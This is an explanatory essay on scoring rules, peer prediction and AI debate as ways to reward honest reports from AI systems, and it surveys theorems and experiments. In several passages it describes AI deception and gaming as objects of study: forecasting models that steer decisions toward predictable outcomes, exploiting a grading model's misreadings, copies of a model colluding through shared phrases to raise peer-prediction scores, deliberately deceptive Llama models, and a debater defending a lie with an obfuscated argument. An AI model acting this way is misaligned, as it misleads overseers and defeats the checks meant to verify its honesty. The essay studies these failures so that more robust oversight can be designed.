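The hospital judges each treatment by the most favourable forecast for it and picks the better treatment. Suppose both forecasters falsely report a risk of 95% with extra care and honestly report 90% without. The hospital withholds the care, and both score zero. If one of them instead reports the true 20% risk with extra care, the hospital gives the care and that forecaster scores 0.75² = 0.56 at its rival's expense. The shared lie is therefore not an equilibrium.

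Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium for any number of actions and two or more forecasters. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and all forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also shows that, among symmetric scoring rules, only those with this zero-sum form can provide such incentives, so these incentives are unlikely to arise in training by accident.

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Honesty is also not a dominant strategy. Suppose the true risk is 50% with extra care and 60% without it, and one forecaster reports 50% with it and 100% without it. If its rival reports 49% without extra care, the hospital withholds the care. The rival's forecast is then wrong by 11 points and the first forecaster's by 40, so the rival scores about 0.15 instead of the zero it would get by being honest. Smaller errors about the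 treatment the hospital doesn't choose may not lower a forecaster's score.

Hudson claims that the method is efficient even with very many actions. The decision maker splits the actions into two halves, asks for a forecast of what will happen if it chooses from each half, and keeps the better half. It repeats this until one action is left, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million actions. One comparison is enough if a forecaster with a separate reward first predicts which action the decision maker will take. The decision maker then compares that action with all the others as a group.

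These figures include only the number of comparisons and leave out computation. To predict what will happen if the decision maker chooses from half a million actions, a forecaster has to know which action the decision maker would eventually choose. If the actions are ways to allocate packages of items, finding the best one is the same NP-hard problem that the auctioneer faced. The method transfers that work to the forecasters, and Hudson doesn't analyse how hard it is for them to find an equilibrium.

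Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A random neural network set the true probabilities. The decision maker usually, but not always, chose actions with good predicted outcomes. The training let forecasting models learn how their forecasts affected the decision. Models trained on the ordinary logarithmic score became the most accurate about the actions taken, because their forecasts steered the decision maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and results kept improving.

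In a second experiment, Hudson retrained models that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training with two slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and further than removing the incentive to steer did. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the simulation was tiny and both forecasts came from the same model. AISI's agenda still lists as an open problem what to reward when a forecast changes the probability it describes.

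### Scoring written answers

Most reports from AI systems are text, not probabilities. Developers already use the logarithmic rule to train language models on text, by scoring the probability the model gave to each next word. This rewards predicting the wording accurately, whether or not the claims are true. Wu and Hartline (2024) note in *Elicitation GPT* that such training can score "I don't know" below a wrong answer, because the phrase is rare in the data.

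Wu and Hartline score the meaning of a text instead. In their example, students review one another's homework, and an instructor's reviews serve as the correct answers. A language model first lists the points made in the instructor's reviews of all the submissions for one assignment, such as whether the first step of a proof is correct. It then records whether each review agrees or disagrees with each point, which shows how common each mistake is. Next, it records whether a student's review agrees with, disagrees with or omits each point. Finally, a formula based on a proper scoring rule compares the student's answers with the instructor's, treating an omitted point as a report of the usual frequency.

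Suppose the first step is wrong in 20% of submissions and the formula uses the quadratic rule. A student who finds the mistake loses nothing by reporting it and 0.64 by staying silent. A student who hasn't read the submission loses, on average, 0.16 by saying nothing, 0.20 by saying the step is correct and 0.80 by saying it is wrong. In their tests, Wu and Hartline use a different proper rule, which they designed earlier with two colleagues to encourage effort.

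Honesty is provably a student's best strategy if the language model reads every text perfectly and the student either knows the truth about a point or knows only how common the mistake is. The second condition excludes a student who is 60% sure of a mistake, since the method cannot record partial confidence.

The guarantee is weaker if the language model makes errors, but a student who hasn't looked at the submission still can't score better on average than by writing "I don't know", even with a text designed to confuse the model. However the model misreads the text, it produces a list of answers, and no fixed list scores better on average than the usual frequencies. Asking a language model to grade the review directly doesn't give this protection, and Wu and Hartline found wordings that raised the grade.

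The weaker guarantee doesn't cover a student who has read the submission. If the language model that reads the reviews tends to mistake polite criticism for approval, a student who knows this may score higher by writing something other than an honest, polite review. An AI system that can predict how the model will interpret each sentence could exploit such errors more systematically. The incentive to be honest therefore depends on both the scoring rule and how well the model understands the text.

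Wu and Hartline tested the method on 628 reviews by 59 students in three university courses, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They ranked the students by average text score and compared the ranking with the instructor's scores for the reviews and with the students' overall grades. The text scores matched the instructor's scores better than traditional scores for numerical reviews did, and they matched overall grades better than the instructor's scores did. These comparisons are imprecise because each course had only 12 to 24 students, and they don't test whether students would write more honestly under the rule.

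*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) builds on this method by choosing a proper scoring rule whose scores come close to human preferences. The operator still needs a trusted text to compare each answer with. In the homework example, an instructor has to review the same submission as the students, so the method saves only the work of grading their reviews.

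## Can honest answers be rewarded when nobody can check them?

An operator can score a rain forecast by waiting to see whether it rains, but no later event settles whether a film is good, and checking whether a long program is secure may take more work than the answer is worth. In such cases, the operator can still score participants' answers by comparing them with one another. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed this method, called peer prediction, in 2005. It usually takes little computation, but each participant's incentive to be honest depends on what the others do.

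### Two reviewers

Alice and Bob review the same programs, and each privately concludes that a program is flawed or sound. Out of every 100 programs, both conclude that 8 are flawed and 68 are sound. Only Alice finds a flaw in 12 of the others, and only Bob finds a flaw in the remaining 12. The operator knows these frequencies but never learns which programs are really flawed.

Paying the reviewers whenever they agree would not work. If Alice finds a flaw, there is only an 8 in 20 (40%) chance that Bob has found one too, so she is more likely to match him by saying "sound". Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that paying for agreement is truthful if each participant's own answer is also the one their peer is most likely to give. People with unusual opinions or rare discoveries don't meet that condition.

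Miller and colleagues instead turn Alice's report into a forecast of Bob's. If she says "flawed", the operator records a 40% forecast that Bob will say "flawed". If she says "sound", the operator records 15%, because Bob finds a flaw in 12 of the 80 programs that she considers sound. The operator then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, when Alice has found a flaw, she loses 0.24 points on average by reporting it and 0.30 by hiding it. When she has found none, she loses 0.13 by saying so and 0.19 by claiming to have found one. So Alice does best to report honestly if Bob does.

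Now suppose Bob says "flawed" at random 20% of the time, without reading the programs. Whatever Alice has found, she loses 0.16 on average by saying "sound" and 0.20 by saying "flawed". She does best by calling every program sound, so honesty is not a dominant strategy.

The reviewers could also agree to call every program sound. Each would then lose only about 0.02 per program, compared with an average of 0.15 if both are honest. This agreement is an equilibrium, because a reviewer who broke it alone by saying "flawed" would lose 0.16.

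No payment based only on the two reports can fully solve this problem. If Bob's reports have nothing to do with the programs, they contain no evidence about whether Alice's reports are true. A designer can at best ensure that Alice never does worse by being honest than by lying, and that she does better by being honest when Bob's reports are informative.

### Asking several similar questions

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh showed in 2013 that an operator can better reward honest answers by asking several similar questions. Alice earns a point if her answer about a program matches Bob's answer about the same program, and loses a point if her answer about one program matches his answer about a different one. If both are honest, their answers match 76% of the time on the same program and 68% of the time on different programs, so Alice gains 0.08 points on average. If both always say "sound",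 she earns and loses a point every time, so she gains nothing.

Honesty is still not a dominant strategy, because if Bob reverses all his answers, Alice does best to reverse hers. The operator could learn from the data how their answers are related and adjust the payments. But Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, points out that earlier mechanisms of this kind needed infinitely many tasks to make honesty exactly optimal.

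Kong's mechanism needs only four tasks for yes-or-no questions. It is "dominantly truthful", which means that honesty maximises a participant's average payment whatever strategies the others play. Honesty must also pay strictly more than any other strategy if at least one informative peer is honest, except for a consistent relabelling such as always giving the opposite answer. This second requirement rules out a flat fee, which meets the first only because it pays the same for every strategy.

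### Paying by determinants

The operator divides the programs into two groups. For each group, it counts how often both reviewers said "flawed", how often both said "sound", and how often each was alone in saying "flawed". It then calculates

D = (both "flawed") × (both "sound") − (only Alice "flawed") × (only Bob "flawed").

For each group, D is the determinant of the two-by-two table of joint reports. Each reviewer's payment is the product of the two groups' D values.

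Suppose there are five programs in each group. In the first group, Alice and Bob agree that two programs are flawed and two are sound, and only Alice calls the fifth flawed, so D = 4. In the second, they agree that one is flawed and three are sound, and only Bob calls the fifth flawed, so D = 3. The payment is the product of the two determinants, 12. If Alice had called every program sound, both determinants and the payment would have been zero. If she had reversed all her answers, the determinants would have been −4 and −3, and the payment would still have been 12.

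Honesty is optimal because lying can't increase the size of the determinant. With probabilities in place of counts, the determinant is 0.08 × 0.68 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04 when both reviewers are honest. Any rule Alice uses to turn her conclusions into reports multiplies this determinant by a number between −1 and 1. For example, if she reports only half of the flaws she finds, it falls to 0.02. Only honesty and complete reversal leave its size unchanged. Bob's rule also multiplies the determinant by a number, which Alice can't affect. The average payment is proportional to the square of the result, so Alice can never raise it by lying, even if Bob lies. If Bob answers at random, his number is zero and Alice earns nothing on average, whatever she reports.

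The same argument works for questions with C possible answers, using a C-by-C table. The determinant is a sum of products of C entries, and the operator can estimate each product without bias from C separate tasks. Two groups of C tasks give two independent estimates of the determinant, whose product averages to the determinant squared, so 2C tasks are enough. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes an older framework that pays participants the mutual information between their reports. The usual formula for mutual information contains logarithms, and no fixed number of tasks gives an unbiased estimate of it.

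Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proves that 2C is also the minimum number of tasks. With fewer, a mechanism must pay everyone zero on average if it pays nothing on average for independent reports and never lets participants gain by garbling their answers. The limit is stricter when participants choose from different numbers of answers. If Alice gives a film one to five stars and Bob says only whether he liked it, no mechanism with a finite number of tasks can meet these conditions and pay Alice anything on average.

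Kong's mechanism takes almost no computation for yes-or-no questions, but its payments are very noisy. With four programs and the frequencies above, an honest reviewer earns 0.0064 on average, but each payment is zero about 98% of the time and 1 or −1 otherwise. Even with 100 programs, the standard deviation is about as large as the average payment. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies how quickly this variance falls as participants answer more questions.

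### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Kong assumes that the tasks are independent and look alike beforehand, that participants do not communicate, and that each participant applies the same rule separately to every task. An AI system that receives a batch of questions can easily break the last assumption by choosing all its answers together.

Suppose Alice and Bob review four programs in the same order, and Bob answers "flawed, sound, flawed, sound" without reading them. If the operator puts the first two programs in one group and the last two in the other, Alice earns 1 by giving the same answers as Bob, while honest answers earn her zero on average. According to *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026), when each participant can choose their answers to all the tasks together, honesty remains an equilibrium but is no longer a dominant strategy, even for yes-or-no questions.

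Giving each participant the tasks in a separate random order makes such patterns harder to use. But participants can still coordinate using the content of a task. Suppose two copies of a model call a program flawed whenever its name begins with a letter from A to M, which is true of half the programs. They always agree, so the determinant of the joint probabilities is 0.25, compared with 0.04 for honest reviewers, and their average payment is 39 times as large.

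The mechanism can also rank participants by the quality of their answers when the right answers are unknown. Kong proves that, with at least three informative participants, those whose answers are more closely related to the truth earn more on average. The result requires participants' answers to be independent given the truth. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so a high payment could reflect a shared error.

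### When finding the answer is costly

So far, Alice and Bob have known their conclusions without effort. In *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025) study participants who must pay for their information. Contributors collect measurements that scatter around an unknown average, and a broker sells the data to buyers who want to estimate that average. A contributor can collect fewer measurements than the broker requested and invent the rest.

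Chen and colleagues prove that no non-trivial mechanism for this market makes honesty a dominant strategy. If every contributor has a dominant strategy, nobody collects any data. To see why, suppose Alice could collect 100 measurements at 1 euro each, and the other contributors collect nothing, so their submissions contain no information about the true average. If Alice invents 100 numbers scattered around 5, the broker must pay her what it would pay for real measurements if the true average were 5. That is at least as much as honest work would guarantee her, since she doesn't know the true average either, and she saves 100 euros.

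Kong's theorem holds because the participants in Kong's model get their information without effort. If Bob answers at random, Alice earns zero on average whether or not she is honest, so she would stop reading the programs if doing so took even slight effort. Kong notes that no mechanism can reward effort when nobody else makes any. An AI system that has to search a program for flaws is more like the contributors in the data market, so its honesty has to depend on an equilibrium in which the others are honest too.

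Chen and colleagues construct such an equilibrium with only two contributors. To get 100 measurements, the broker asks the cheapest contributor for 99 and the second cheapest for one. It lowers both payments in proportion to the squared difference between the two reported averages. The broker sets the penalty so that a contributor who charges 1 euro per measurement and collects k of them has an average total cost of k + 99²/k, apart from a constant. That cost is lowest at k = 99, at 198 euros, and rises to 246 euros if the contributor collects only 50.

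If the second contributor charges 3 euros, involving them costs society only 2 euros more than giving all the work to the cheapest contributor. Chen and colleagues show that no mechanism with an honest equilibrium can do better. The payments are simple to calculate but vary widely. In this example, the first contributor's payment for 99 euros of work has a standard deviation of about 14,000 euros, and the contributor will sometimes owe the broker money. The broker can reduce this variation by dividing the work evenly, but that costs more when one contributor is cheaper than the other.

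### When a higher score is not proportionally better

These guarantees concern average scores. A participant who is rewarded only for passing a threshold may prefer a lie that scores lower on average but is more likely to pass.

In a mechanism called the peer truth serum, the payment for agreeing on an answer is 1 divided by that answer's usual frequency. In the example with Alice and Bob, agreeing on "flawed" pays 5 and agreeing on "sound" pays 1.25. If Bob is honest, Alice earns 1.25 per program on average by being honest and only 1 by calling every program flawed. But she earns 5 on only 8% of programs by being honest, compared with 20% by always saying "flawed". If she gets a bonus only when she earns 5, she will call every program flawed, even when she thinks it is sound.

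Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition, stochastic-dominance truthfulness. If the peer is honest, an honest participant must have at least as high a chance as a liar of reaching any given score:

Pr(honest score ≥ t) ≥ Pr(score from lying ≥ t) for every t and every lie.

Honesty is then best for everyone who prefers higher scores, whatever their attitude to risk. Zhang and colleagues found no existing mechanism that meets this condition without strong assumptions about how the answers are related. They think mechanisms with complex scores, including Kong's, are unlikely to meet it.

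A lottery can restore the guarantee. If scores range from 0 to 5, the operator divides each score by 5 and uses the result as the participant's chance of winning a fixed prize. Alice now has a 25% chance of winning if she is honest and a 20% chance if she always says "flawed". With only one prize, everyone who wants it prefers the higher chance. Miller and colleagues had already suggested this for people who dislike risk.

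The lottery adds noise, which makes it harder to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by dividing the questions into groups, holding a lottery for each, and averaging the results. For yes-or-no questions, they also propose fixing in advance how many answers of each kind will count. If the operator sets the number of "flawed" answers at 20 out of 100 and Alice gives only five, the operator changes 15 of her "sound" answers, chosen at random, to "flawed" and then pays her for agreeing with Bob. Alice gains nothing by saying "sound" too often, because the operator resets the total. This method meets the stronger condition if Bob is more likely to find a flaw when Alice finds one than when she doesn't. In simulations, it usually distinguished effort from guessing better than the other methods that meet the condition. With three or more possible answers,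 it is truthful only on average.

### A small model as the scorer

Few useful answers from a language model fit into a table of joint reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to free text. (Tianyi Alex Qiu is not the Qiu who proved the lower bounds for auctions.) Several participant models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. The expert can be much weaker than the participants.

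To score Alice's answer against Bob's, the operator asks the expert for the probability of Bob's text before and after showing the expert Alice's answer. Alice's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. In one example, the logarithm fell from −309.0 to −325.4 when the expert saw a participant's answer, so that participant lost 16.4 points. The operator repeats this for every ordered pair of participants and every expert, which takes n²m rounds for n participants and m experts. Four participants and one expert need 16 rounds per question, and 20 participants and three experts need 1,200. The algorithm also scores the experts' probabilities with the logarithmic rule, which gives the experts a reason to be honest too.

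The number of rounds is polynomial, and the computing time is moderate in practice. Qiu and colleagues report that scoring two models with 8 billion parameters on about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours of GPU time. Having a language model judge one such model's answers directly took 10 to 30 hours.

Their main theorem states that honesty by all participants and experts is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average payoff. An honest participant's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the others' answers, which it can't increase by changing its answer without new information. The theorem assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs about how the participants' private answers are related. If these beliefs vary, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium in large pools of participants and experts drawn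 from the same population. "Honest" here means reporting one's own conclusion, so if all the models share a misconception, they have an incentive to repeat it.

### Experiments with deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy below its original 50.8%. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and scored the answers using an expert model with only 135 million parameters. Finally, they trained the deceptive model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each question over the lowest-scoring one.

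| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after the longest recovery training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Scores from the tiny expert produced better results than verdicts from a judge with 7 billion parameters, but the recovery was far from complete. Because the training used a fixed set of scored answers, the model could not try different lies and learn which ones scored well. The training also used only the ranking of the scores, while the theorem concerns their averages.

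In other experiments, Qiu and colleagues tested how well peer prediction scores distinguished honest from deceptive copies of the same model. A language model acting as a judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked well even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it tended to improve as the gap widened. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on what the other participant has written, because it can't predict an answer unaided as often as a capable expert can, so a misleading answer makes its prediction worse by a larger amount. They saw the same trend with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

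The pattern is uneven, however. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model above the deceptive one on 80% of questions. When that 3-billion-parameter model was the expert for a 7-billion-parameter model, the honest copy scored higher on only 44%. In another test, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some answers that people can check.

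It also worked best where answers are easiest to check. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics topics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### Models that coordinate

The theorems of Qiu and colleagues cover the case where one participant lies while the others are honest. In one experiment with four participants, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored a single deceptive participant lower than the honest ones, but scored the deceptive participants higher when there were two or three of them. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert still scored the honest participants higher when two were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three were.

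These deceptive participants were instructed to mislead, but not to raise one another's scores. Participants trained on the scores could learn to do so, for example by including the same unusual phrases in every answer, which would make each answer easier to predict from the others. Copies of one model might settle on such phrases without communicating. Choosing participants from different model families makes this harder, and Qiu and colleagues found similar results with mixed families. But they did not test models trying to coordinate, and they leave protection against collusion as an open problem.

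## Can debate make honesty both the winning strategy and an affordable one?

In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer before a weaker judge, whose verdict sets their rewards. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point, and the judge only has to settle that. The debater defending the truth can always win if both have unlimited computing power, but when their power is limited, a liar can win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Newer protocols prevent this, but each either makes the debaters write out everything or works only for some kinds of argument.

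### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, compete in a zero-sum game. Alice gives an answer and defends it, Bob attacks it, and a judge picks the winner.

"AI Safety via Debate" proved that a polynomial-time judge can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it also contains much harder problems.

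*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches the argument. Suppose a program would run for 2⁵⁰ steps, more than a quadrillion, and Alice claims that it ends with "yes". She writes down what the computer's memory would contain halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of the computation does not lead where she says, and Bob points to that half. Alice then gives the memory contents at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After 50 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge checks. If Alice's claim is true and she describes the memory correctly each time, Bob can't find a false half, so she wins.

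Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that the result still holds if the computation can call on a black box, such as a person who answers questions that no program can settle.

### How much the judge has to read

Human time is scarce, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits the judge has to read. They use a technique called cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. If the calculation consists of a million logical operations, the judge reads the 20 bits that identify Bob's step. It then reads three of Alice's bits, the result of that operation and its two inputs, and checks whether the result follows.

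In general, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, where s is the number of operations in the calculation. It can't manage with many fewer, because a judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, has fewer than 2ᵏ different bits it could ever read. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge therefore has to read at least 20 bits. Choosing at random which bits to read would save only about three.

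Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits to decide a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That figure is actually the lower limit, and their formula gives 43 bits, which is still tiny, if the judge's calculation takes a trillion operations. But the theorem assumes that Bob can always find the mistake, and the researchers leave open how much a judge must read when the debaters' computing power is limited.

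That case matters more in practice. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that no physical machine is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone those of PSPACE. They expect an AI system's advantage over people to come mainly from what it has learned about the world.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Suppose Alice falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. She supports this with four subclaims: no number from 2 to 24 divides it, none from 25 to 47, none from 48 to 70, and none from 71 to 92. She can stop at 92 because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Bob works out that 8,633 is 89 × 97 and attacks the last subclaim. Alice has to split that range into smaller ones, and after a few rounds the judge divides 8,633 by 89.

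Now suppose the number is the product of two random 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly learn that it is composite by running the Miller-Rabin test, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a feasible way to find them. Alice can still claim that the number is prime and split the possible factors into four ranges. Bob knows that one of her subclaims is false but not which one. If he guesses in every round, his chance of reaching the factor is about one in 10³⁰⁰.

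This is an obfuscated argument, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) retells her example and notes that obfuscation had already emerged in practical tests of debate.

The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob says her argument has a flaw he can't locate, because Bob could say the same about a true claim. If the number were prime, Alice could present the same four subclaims. Training on the judge's verdicts would therefore reward Alice for giving an answer she knows is false.

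### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a first fix, called doubly-efficient debate. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person can judge one at a time. Bob then points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any flaw by checking each step against the earlier steps it relies on.

To defend her false claim about the 600-digit number, Alice would have to write out a division for every possible factor, which she can't do. If the number were prime, she could write out the steps of a fast primality test instead.

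The drawback is the length of the argument. A system that proposes a large change to a program would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. If an argument has ten levels and each claim rests on five subclaims, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, claims at the bottom level. The judge looks at only one of them, but the debaters have to go through them all.

### Putting probabilities on subclaims

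Prover-estimator debate keeps the argument short by letting Bob, the estimator, admit that he doesn't know where the flaw is. Alice, the prover, still splits claims into subclaims, but Bob only says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to say where he is wrong.

At the start, Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A round then runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
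2. She splits the claim into subclaims. A rule that everyone accepts in advance determines whether the claim is true, given the answers to the subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The operator draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
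5. Alice chooses the subclaim on which the debate continues.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw. The game is zero-sum between Alice and Bob, and the stakes rise each round.

In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob reports that the number is certainly composite and that exactly one of the four ranges contains a factor, with each range equally likely. Each of Alice's subclaims then has a probability of 75%. If a judge could look up the truth about the range Alice chooses, and she said that 75% was too low, she would gain 0.25 in three cases out of four and lose 0.75 in the fourth, for an average gain of zero. To gain on average, she would have to know more than Bob about where the factor lies.

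### Stable and unstable arguments

Bob could abuse this freedom to attack a true claim. Suppose Alice honestly supports a claim with 100 true subclaims, all of which have to hold. Bob reports that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His report implies that the claim is certainly false, but it still gives each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. Alice can show only that his probability for a subclaim is off by one percentage point, which earns her very little.

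The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, under any joint probabilities that give each subclaim's answer at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For the argument with 100 subclaims, ρ is 100.

Suppose a claim is true if most of its five subclaims are, and four of them are true. To overturn the conclusion, Bob has to suggest that at least two of those four are false. If he spreads his doubt as thinly as possible across the four, each is false with probability 1/2, so ρ is 2.

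The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. The old definition of stability limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. In the example with 100 subclaims, Bob's error is large by that measure, because he treats the last subclaim as certainly false if the other 99 hold. But Alice can only challenge the probability of a single subclaim by itself, and the new definition uses those probabilities.

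The same question can have both stable and unstable arguments. The argument from four ranges of possible factors is unstable, because one false subclaim would overturn it. Alice could instead use 99 runs of the Miller-Rabin test, with numbers the judge picks at random, to defend a true claim that a number is prime. A prime passes every run, and a composite number fails at least three-quarters of them on average. If the rule is that most runs must succeed, ρ is about 2.

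Alice needs only one stable argument whose subclaims she can answer. If she can't find one, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and note that empirical claims often rest on many pieces of evidence. They suggest checking mathematical proofs by computer, because these usually depend on every step, and using debate for fuzzier claims.

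### The price of the equilibrium

An honest Alice with a stable argument can win against any Bob. But Bob's strategy for defeating a dishonest Alice depends on how she behaves, so the theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then plays his best response. In every such equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided she has stable arguments that she can carry through for nearly all of them. To approach this equilibrium in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update of Alice.

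The guarantee has a price. A debate takes at most on the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ / η²

calls to a system with Alice's abilities. Here q is the number of subclaims per claim, n is the length of the question in bits, and d is the number of levels. The last symbol, η, is the most that a dishonest Alice can still gain on average from errors in Bob's probabilities. The factor q × 2^(3q) is 1,536 for three subclaims, 16,384 for four and 163,840 for five. It grows so fast because Bob has to give a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers.

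η also has to be very small. With ten levels and ρ = 2, the protocol guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/2,048. For 95% of her answers to be correct, η has to be a hundredth of that. With five subclaims per claim and a 1,000-bit question, the formula then gives about 7 × 10²¹ calls, whereas the fully written argument has only 9.8 million claims.

This is an upper limit that ignores constant factors, and a trained estimator might need far less computation. Each extra level multiplies the computation by roughly ρ² and the length of the full argument by q. The formula therefore guarantees an eventual saving only if ρ² is smaller than q, and in this example the saving appears only for arguments with far more than ten levels.

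### An estimator that nobody can afford to build

The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no efficient way to find him. The proof starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely. It then looks for a test, built from Alice's own abilities, that can tell his probabilities from the truth, and uses that test to correct them. After a limited number of corrections, no such test remains. The finished Bob is fairly small because he only has to repeat these corrections, but working out each correction requires the true answers, which can take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the algorithm cannot be run.

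Running the protocol may therefore take little computation while the designer's search for a good Bob takes a lot. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems, includes this search problem. AISI suspects that the search requires exponential time and asks for a proof or a counterexample, and for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time method would work. The question appears to be still open as of October 2026. A developer who trains Bob on actual debates may find a good estimator anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

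### Picking subclaims at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* by giving Bob a much simpler job. Their protocol covers the same class of stable arguments, but Bob neither estimates probabilities nor looks for the flaw. Three of the four authors had found the error in the earlier theorem.

In one example, Alice says a claim holds because most of 99 published papers support it. If she says 66 do, the claim can be false only if she has misdescribed at least 17 of them. Bob then has about a one-in-four chance of finding a misdescribed paper by picking one of the 66 at random. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and a random pick might have only a 1-in-50 chance of finding that error. Bob may then object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses at once.

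The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity. A set of Alice's answers to the subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would change the conclusion. Each subclaim i gets a weight tᵢ of at least zero, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9, and with 50, each gets a weight of 1, for a total of 50. Computed at the correct answers, the fractional block sensitivity equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable.

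In each round, Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob computes the subclaims' weights by solving a linear program. If the weights total more than a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues there. At the bottom level, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's judgment.

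If Alice's answer to the current claim is false, her false answers to the subclaims form a sensitive block, since correcting them would change the conclusion. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Repeating the debate on the order of ρᵈ × log n times makes it very likely that she loses at least once.

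With ten levels, five subclaims per claim and ρ = 2, a lie makes Alice lose a single debate with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates would expose her 99% of the time. Alice would give about 236,000 answers in those debates, compared with the 9.8 million claims in the full argument. But each debate ends with a human judgement, so the method can require about 4,700 human judgements, whereas doubly-efficient debate requires one.

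Bob's calculation is easy when the rule is a majority vote, but for an arbitrary rule the linear program may have up to 2^q conditions, one for each sensitive block. Alice has to be able to answer every subclaim she puts forward, so her work can still be hard.

### Is honesty really a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is exactly true for Alice if she has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims, because she then wins every debate, even against the kind of contingent strategy that upset the auctions. If all her arguments are too sensitive, an honest Alice always loses, so a defeat doesn't prove that her answer was wrong. A lie with a stable argument, meanwhile, might survive a single debate.

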